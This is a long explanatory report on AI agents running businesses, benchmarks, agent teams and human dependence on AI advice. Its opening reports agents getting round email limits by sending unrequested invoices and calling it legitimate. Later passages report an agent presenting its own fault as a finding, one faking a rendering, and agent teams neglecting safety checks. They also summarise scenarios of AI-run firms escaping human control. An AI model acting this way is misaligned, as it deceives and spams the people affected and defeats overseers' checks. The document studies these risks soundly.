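Qwen 3.8 set up a service that audited public software projects and emailed free reports to their owners. When Qwen reached its email limit, it bought a second email service, which soon blocked it too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for audits they hadn't ordered and it hadn't done. Stripe, the payment company, emails each invoice to the customer, so the invoices got round the limit. In its written reasoning, Qwen called such an invoice "a legitimate sales action".

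Grok 4.5 sold a CV-rewriting service. It collected addresses from an online forum where people were looking for work, and one of them complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. After reaching its own limit, Grok also used Stripe to send $81 of invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and cancelled all the invoices.

Most of the other agents spent more than half their time paused, having set themselves to do nothing until a later time. Muse was paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

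The trial is a weak measure of earning power. Each model had one attempt, and Bottleneck Labs didn't give any people the same $300 and three days. Most human founders would probably have had no revenue after three days either. The invoices are more informative, because two models from different companies found the same way around a limit meant to prevent spam. People stopped them fairly easily, but only after the recipients had complained.

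### Tests of professional work

An agent could be a poor entrepreneur and still do most of a firm's work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI on real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark has 240 projects, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and just under $600 per project. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and a project counts as a success only if the AI's version is at least as good.

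The best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newest scores from Scale Labs are 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project.

Other benchmarks give very different impressions:

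- **GDPval**, from OpenAI, uses realistic tasks from many American occupations. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it, but Epoch AI noted that the economic impact of AI remained muted.
- **APEX-Agents** sets multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. The highest score in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5%, for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Mercor built the test itself.
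- **GDPx** covers fields where its makers expect the most valuable uses of advanced AI, including chip design and finance. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, gave the best model's score as 12%.

Most of this spread comes from which tasks each test includes and how it marks them. Even a high score would not show that AI could run a firm, because a manager often has to decide what the task is before starting it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the first three of these benchmarks and concluded that high scores would not imply that AI could do digital jobs from end to end, because the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

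Epoch AI came closer to a real employer's view by testing models on its own staff's work. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye stressed that 65% is still a failed task, since an employer would reject the work or send it back.

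A second round in November included two newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

"None on any task" is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. The test also compares models with the staff of one specialised research group, so the result may not apply to a typical office.

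### The mistakes that recur

AI agents lose track of what has happened over long periods. An agent works from a written record of events. When the record grows too long to process, the agent relies on its own notes and treats any mistakes in them as fact. In an early Andon Labs simulation, a Claude model tried to contact the FBI about a $2 daily fee. Newer models stay coherent for much longer.

People also talk AI systems into bad deals. Developers train chatbots to be helpful to whoever is writing to them, so a chatbot running a shop may give away stock or sell it at a loss when customers ask. A few such deals can cancel the profit from many ordinary sales. For example, if an ordinary sale earns $1 and a discounted tungsten cube loses $50, selling one cube wipes out the profit from 50 ordinary sales.

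In November's research tasks, Hong found that models accepted their first attempts too readily and preferred their own output to better human work. In an October experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Hong and colleagues found that it presented the empty runs as a key finding about the models instead of a fault in its own set-up.

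Finally, AI systems make things up. Claudius's invented blazer was harmless, but in another case a customer could have paid for the invention. GPT-5.5 was asked for a picture of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. It built a crude model but used an image generator to make the attractive picture. Someone has to open the 3D file to catch this. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted 6.25%.

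The newest models may no longer make the crudest of these errors. After using Fable 5.2 before its release, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's weaknesses are no longer mainly simple mistakes or hallucinations. The remaining weaknesses may be harder for a manager to spot.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* whatever happened before, and the job fails if any step fails. The chance that the whole job succeeds is then *pⁿ*.

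| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right would therefore finish a 100-step job only about a third of the time. Getting 99.9% right would raise that to about 90%, so a small improvement in a model can greatly increase what it can do alone.

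Checking and repair change the result just as much. If a check catches a failed step with probability *c*, and a repair then works with probability *r*, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*cr*. When *p* is 99% and both *c* and *r* are 90%, each step succeeds 99.81% of the time, and the 100-step job succeeds 83% of the time instead of 37%. If the checker tends to miss the same errors as the worker and catches only 30% of failures, the job succeeds 48% of the time.

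Real work is more forgiving than this formula in some ways. A shop survives most bad sales, and a programmer can go back to a broken step the next day. In the Remote Labor Index, models' success doesn't fall as projects take people longer, which is another reason not to apply the formula too literally. A model that can write code in minutes that would take a person hours may still fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly. Checking does help in practice, though. The Center for AI Safety got better work from its agents when a separate critic agent reviewed each project and sent it back for changes.

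### When agents work in teams

A business run by AI would presumably use many agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often check less when they work together, though having more of them ought to make checking easier. The researchers, two of whom were at Anthropic, compared single agents with teams in which a project manager and eight programmers all used the same Claude model.

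In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, conflicted by design. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, catching enough of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

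With the stronger models, teams caught a much smaller share of cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. For two weaker models, it was 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. So a test of one agent doesn't predict how a team of them will behave, and neither does a test of the team on a different task.

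Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it missed patients. When they did discover the problem, they were less likely to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after allowing for differences in testing, discovery and repair. The link was weaker in the news task.

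Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the job of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent.

That remedy takes little effort, and human organisations use it too. It deals with neglect but would do much less about a correlated failure, because the safety lead in these teams was another copy of the model whose work it checked.

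## How much do people depend on AI advice?

People consult AI far more than they did two years ago, and in experiments even specialists often follow wrong advice from it. Most people who consult AI can still check its advice against something else, such as a scan, a colleague or an election office. In Christiano's scenario, the people who still make decisions also rely on AI advice, but few of them have another way to find out what is happening.

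### Four kinds of dependence

Suppose the director of a hospital is worried about deaths from sepsis. She could depend on AI in four ways:

- **For facts:** how many patients died of sepsis last year?
- **For interpretation:** why did deaths rise in the spring?
- **For recommendations:** should the hospital install an alarm that warns nurses of early sepsis?
- **For judging results:** six months later, has the alarm saved lives?

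If the AI system gets a fact wrong, misreads the cause or recommends a useless alarm, deaths will stay high. Anyone who counts them will learn that something in the advice was wrong, even without knowing what. The director loses this check if the same system also decides which deaths count as sepsis and writes the report on the alarm. A mistaken idea about sepsis could then affect both the advice and its evaluation, and she would read that the alarm had worked. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* describes a similar risk in businesses that use AI agents, where a wrong judgment can carry over into execution, evaluation and the next plan.

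All of this can happen even if the system is honest. But it undermines Christiano's fallback of following the AI's advice and waiting to see how things turn out, because that works only if people can see the result.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts doctors to possible sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that when researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have noticed how often the model was wrong.

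### Who asks AI for advice

The share of US adults who use AI at work every day rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). These figures measure use rather than dependence, and they include people who only use AI for small tasks such as rewriting an email.

In a 2025 survey by SAP, which sells AI software to businesses, 44% of senior executives at large American companies said that AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned. In an experiment that *Harvard Business Review* published that year, more than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then discussed it either with each other or with ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and made worse forecasts than those who talked to colleagues. But the experiment covered only one share over one month, and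 a jump in the price would have made the optimistic forecasts look better.

The evidence on how much officials depend on AI advice is mostly anecdotal. Sweden's prime minister at the time, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that members of the British parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches. Neither case shows how often the advice changes a decision.

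Doctors have taken up AI quickly, though mainly for paperwork. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, 66% of doctors used AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier, but a much smaller share used it to help with diagnosis.

**Voters** are more reluctant to rely on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults. In that poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, but only 10% to decide whom to vote for. In a March poll, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 63% were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate, though roughly 24% used chatbots to check something they had seen online or heard from someone.

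Voters have some reason to be wary of AI advice. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions that people commonly type into Google. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). The services also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

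NPR covered the test in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Anthropic, whose model Claude did worst, responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

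### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

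People who know that AI advice can be wrong can still be misled by it. A trial in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70% of the doctors chose to use the advice, NEJM Clinician reported.

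Both experiments compare good advice with bad advice, so the gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the two effects separately by having 46 skin doctors answer each question alone before seeing the AI's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their mistakes but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

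Citations strongly affected which advice the doctors accepted. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if the AI's sources didn't seem to support its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that showing sources, a common remedy for AI mistakes, can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

People are also more likely to miss something when the AI they are using misses it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

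The damage from automation bias depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. AI advice moved their estimates across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes were for the worse. In the trial of a lung pathology model reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. That model displayed a wrong answer just 120 times, so the pathologists had few chances to follow bad advice.

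There is less evidence of automation bias in ordinary clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in which a chatbot prepared patients' information before they saw a specialist. A program could barely distinguish the specialists' notes written with the chatbot from those written without it, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying its output. People can also rely too much on human advice. In one experiment, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

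### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on AI for a task may become worse at doing it without AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced an AI tool to highlight adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the tool arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

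The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. It wasn't randomized, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Nobody knows whether the decline lasted. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill in medicine.

Not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to check an AI's advice, because the more they use the AI, the less able they are to notice its mistakes.

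### Handing over judgment in conversation

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied dependence outside the laboratory. They used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas than in others, occurring in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

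In one pattern, users asked what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, including emojis, along with how many hours to wait before replying. They appeared to send these messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". Most people who regret following advice probably never tell the chatbot, so the study likely undercounts harm.

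Users gave a thumbs-up to the worrying conversations more often than to others. Developers use people's ratings to train chatbots, so a company that trained on approval alone could unintentionally produce an adviser that encourages people to hand over their judgment. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

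### When dependence is justified

In some tasks, people who rely on AI do better than people who don't. The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomized 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the AI group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

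Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those working without it (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, and AI cut the reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), though that difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

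The radiologists depended on AI for facts and for a recommendation about who needed a second look. The researchers judged the results without depending on it, using a comparison group without AI and counting cancers that came to light later, so the trial gives good grounds for trusting the system. Hospitals have to keep checking after a trial ends. When British screening centres tried Google's mammography system on live cases, the data differed enough from earlier data that the system needed recalibrating, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

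People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly beat AI alone. If that pattern holds, a doctor who reviews an AI's diagnosis may add accountability but not much accuracy.

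### When advice becomes control

One way to measure an adviser's power is to count how often different advice would have changed the decision. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was right and the AI was wrong in 48 cases, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them. By that measure, the AI controlled about a third of the doctors' decisions in those cases.

Three conditions make it hard for a person to resist advice:

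- **The adviser is much better informed.** Then the person can't judge the advice on its content. People defer more when advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.
- **Rejecting the advice is costly.** A doctor who ignores a correct AI recommendation may face a negligence claim, and a commander who stops to check a target may lose the chance to strike.
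- **No independent source exists.** The person can't look up the answer, ask someone who works without AI or measure the result separately.

A voter who asks a chatbot about a registration deadline depends on it fairly little, because the election office publishes the date and checking it takes a minute. The hospital director depends on AI much more if it keeps the records and also evaluates the alarm. Christiano's 2021 story about human chief executives who take their talking points from AI plausibly meets all three conditions. In such cases AI formally only assists, the lowest level on this report's scale, but the person couldn't realistically decide otherwise.

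### Would competing advisers help?

An obvious remedy is to ask several AI systems. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of something close to this, in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three other models, from different families, rated each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't separate the effect of the other models' ratings from that of the reminder.

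The benefit depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three advisers is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and a person follows the majority.

| | Majority is wrong | All three agree on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half of each adviser's errors are common to all three | 5.8% | 5.0% |

When the advisers make independent errors, they almost always disagree if one of them is wrong, so the person knows to look further. In the second row, where the errors are shared, nearly all the majority's mistakes are unanimous, so the person rarely gets that warning.

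The election test suggests that current chatbots don't share all their errors. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT to one in ten. If both were asked the same questions, Claude must have been wrong and ChatGPT right on at least 23% of them. A voter who asked both would often have seen a conflict and could then have called the election office.

However, different AI advisers can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, in one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Advisers may learn from the same data, look up the same outdated web page, or be different products built on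 one model. A leading question can also push all of them towards the same answer.

Competition could even make advice worse if advisers compete for approval, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study preferred the conversations that put their own judgment most at risk. Competition also wouldn't help much if the advisers' errors were correlated, since they could all give the same false answer. A count of deaths that doesn't rely on AI would help the hospital director more than another AI opinion.

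## Why would people hand over so much, and what holds them back?

People hand decisions to AI when it is cheaper or faster than a person, and sometimes because a rival has already done so. Firms face strong competitive pressure to automate decisions they make thousands of times a day, but much less to automate the few large decisions at the top. Laws, habits and the work of reorganising a business slow the handover. Many firms now use AI for something, but outside software and trading it probably still makes a small share of their decisions.

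### What pushes people to hand over decisions

The simplest reason is cost. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) points out that an owner can copy an AI system, run the copies side by side and keep them working day and night. This may not save money, though, because AI agents can be expensive to run.

As AI speeds up work, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a project takes eight days of work and two days of waiting for a manager's approval. If AI cuts the work to an hour, nearly all the remaining time is spent waiting, and the obvious way to save more is to remove the manager from the process. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply this reasoning to whole economies. They argue that slow human decisions would hold back growth, and that firms that want to keep some discretion may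 have to give it up because their rivals have. Their argument assumes AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, so it is weaker for today's systems.

Governments fear falling behind too. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of AI weapons if they use them, but a 99% chance of losing a war if they don't. Such leaders might use the weapons even if losing control of them could lead to human extinction. The numbers are invented, and real leaders would have only a vague idea of either risk, but even a vague fear of losing may be enough to make them take the gamble.

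AI would create a different kind of pressure if, as Christiano expected, it also took over adapting AI systems to new jobs. An AI agent could study a port's records, design a new procedure and test it. The shortage of specialists who understand both ports and AI would then no longer protect the people who run the port from being replaced.

Firms may also automate more than is good for them as a group. Third Bit's *AI Happens* (2026) gives the example of a market with twenty competitors. A firm that lays off workers keeps all the savings on wages, but when those workers spend less, it bears only a twentieth of the lost sales and its rivals bear the rest. The economist Daron Acemoglu uses the term "excessive automation" for replacing workers without making production much cheaper. Governments can make a similar mistake, as Michigan did with its fraud-detection system.

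### Companies that mainly serve one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines where these pressures could lead and tells several versions of a story about a "production web".

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, negotiate faster than the others and increasingly trade with one another. One of them develops a version of the software that can write programs, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, robots and software replace most of the staff, who leave with generous payoffs.

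People receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

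In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to keep up. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch argues that the order hardly matters, because competition to produce more drives every version. So shutting down one company or fixing one AI system would not be enough.

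Competition explains why people hand over control in this story, but it doesn't explain by itself why the result is fatal. These companies have owners, and if each AI system did what its shareholders wanted, they could tell it to stop before the water ran out. Critch therefore adds that the systems' real objectives are opaque products of training that only roughly match "maximise production", and that governments find they can't shut the companies down without something like a civil war.

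Hendrycks and colleagues tell a similar story, the "autonomous economy", in which people's habits matter more. People let AI draft their emails, then give it bigger jobs with less supervision. Companies automate whole departments to keep up with rivals. Business speeds up until people can't follow it, which gives them a reason to hand over still more. They stop learning skills they no longer need, and eventually they can't take the work back.

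The scenario also involves a kind of natural selection, because companies make more copies of the systems that perform best, whatever the reason for their success. A system that follows the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one that follows "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second may earn more and spread. This could happen even if no developer intended it, but only if customers and regulators fail to notice the difference.

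### When does a firm that keeps people in charge lose?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses AI with a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. The comparison is fair in the long run, but power looms took decades to replace manual ones. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, and by the usual estimates Britain still had more than 200,000 handloom weavers forty years later.

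A careful firm can lose some profit to a less careful rival without failing. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million a year, makes a profit of $5 million and spends $2 million on people who approve AI's decisions. If a rival drops the approvals and cuts its prices by 2%, the company can match the cut and still make $3 million. It is in serious trouble only if the approvals cost more than its profit or cause delays that drive customers away. The rival also gains nothing if its unapproved decisions lead to more than $2 million in refunds, lawsuits and bad deals.

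A high-frequency trading firm that waited for a person to approve each order would lose nearly every trade to faster rivals. A hospital is under less pressure to drop human approval, because its patients can't easily switch to another hospital, its mistakes are serious, and a ten-minute delay often does no harm.

Firms can also lose by removing people too early. Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street. Waymo, which had expanded more slowly, outlasted both. The accidents clearly hurt both businesses, though cost also influenced the decisions to give them up.

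Competition should remove people from small, frequent decisions first, because paying a clerk to approve every order is expensive. It might leave people with the large, rare decisions indefinitely, since a board that meets once a month to decide where to build the next factory costs almost nothing compared with sales. That would be reassuring if the board could still judge the choice, but a board that learns everything about its company from AI may have very little control over the decisions it formally makes.

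### What slows adoption

Liability and licensing are probably the strongest limits on handing work to AI, because they remain even when models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that doctors who left their decisions to a chatbot would risk malpractice claims and professional discipline. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, expects regulation to keep AI out of much of the economy until very late.

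A second obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people have but have never written down. A factory's production planner may know that one supplier is always late in August, or that a certain machine has to be stopped for a while after six hours. A model can't learn this from the internet. It could learn it by watching the work, but someone has to allow that, and the model's early mistakes cost money.

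Customers sometimes want to deal with a person, which limits how much work companies hand over to AI. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one. This limit may weaken as AI service improves, though some people will still prefer a human doctor or judge, however good the AI is.

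AI also needs chips and electricity. Growiec and Prettner list energy, the power grid and cooling among the constraints on growth, and expect investment to ease some of them. Until then, companies will use their limited computing power where it earns the most and put off automating many low-value jobs.

The public can also slow the handover. In September's AP-NORC poll, most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Such opinion has little effect on a company's internal software, but it can stop a data centre from being built. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

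### The case for "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, have developed a general theory of these obstacles. They argue that both benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and that wide use takes a long time however good the models are. They don't say that AI will stop improving, and they compare its importance to that of electricity.

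Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides AI's transformation of the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations, laws and customs change. Each stage has its own speed limit. In a talk based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan concludes that the transformation will take decades.

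Radiology is their best example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. A decade later, radiologists' employment and wages were still rising, according to the journalist Derek Thompson. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case automating the tasks one by one wouldn't remove the job. He doesn't think the explanation is that radiologists are better than AI at some particular task.

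Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI systems that don't share human goals, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. Narayanan predicts that most human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them, a change as large as the one from manual labour to running machines. People would stay in charge because they choose to and because their institutions require it. This view directly challenges Christiano's. If they are right, AI could do most of the world's work without making most of the important decisions.

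Slow change in the job market fits their theory. The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026) reported in June that rates of firing, hiring and quitting in America were not high, despite constant headlines about AI layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their theory. Their position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about adoption can test the theory, and that evidence arrives late.

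One reply is that past delays may not last. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's own evidence gives this reply some support. They report that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, under 1% of users tried them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, because it chose the type of model automatically by default and users didn't have to learn a new skill.

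They also observe that in law and science, competition is so strong that gains from AI feed an arms race instead of benefiting society. If one side in a lawsuit uses AI to file three times as many papers, the other side needs AI to read them. This is an argument against large economic benefits, but also a reason to expect people to hand over work they would rather keep.

The claim about choice is the least well-supported part. Supervision is worth paying for only if the supervisor improves the result, and the medical trials described earlier suggest that a doctor who checks a strong AI system may add little accuracy. A firm might keep a supervisor because the law requires one, but give that person no time to disagree.

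Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's research makes that judgment look too confident. They would answer that faster research doesn't change hospital rules. In May 2026 they repeated in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that products, workflows and regulation limit the speed of economic change (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026). They added that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption protects jobs much more than it protects against misuse.

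### How much have people handed over?

Adoption figures vary enormously because they count different things.

In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* drew on a US Census Bureau survey of whether firms had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. Weighted by employment, 11% had. That share had recently fallen by a percentage point, with a sharp drop at firms with more than 250 staff. The European Union's statistics office found faster growth, from 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees in 2024 to 20% in 2025. Both surveys are about a year old, and coding agents in particular have improved a lot since.

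| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in production, weighted by employment | 11% | November 2025 |
| EU firms with ten or more employees using AI | 20% | 2025 |
| US adults using AI at work every day | 23% | November 2026 |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 0.5–3.5% | 2024 |
| AI research at Anthropic that Claude led, by the company's estimate | 26% | August 2026 |

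About 40% of American adults were using generative AI at the time but, according to a figure Narayanan cites, they used it for very little of their working day.

None of these figures measures the share of decisions that AI makes. An insurer counts as one AI user whether it lets AI settle all its small claims or has people settle every claim and only uses a chatbot to polish their letters. Hours of use could even fall as AI took over more of the work, because employees spend no time using an agent that runs a process alone.

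AI companies' records come closer to measuring control because they show what users ask for. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that businesses that had built Claude into their own software delegated whole tasks to it in 77% of cases, compared with about half for people using the chat application. Anthropic profits when adoption looks rapid, and its figures cover only its own customers and don't show how important the tasks were.

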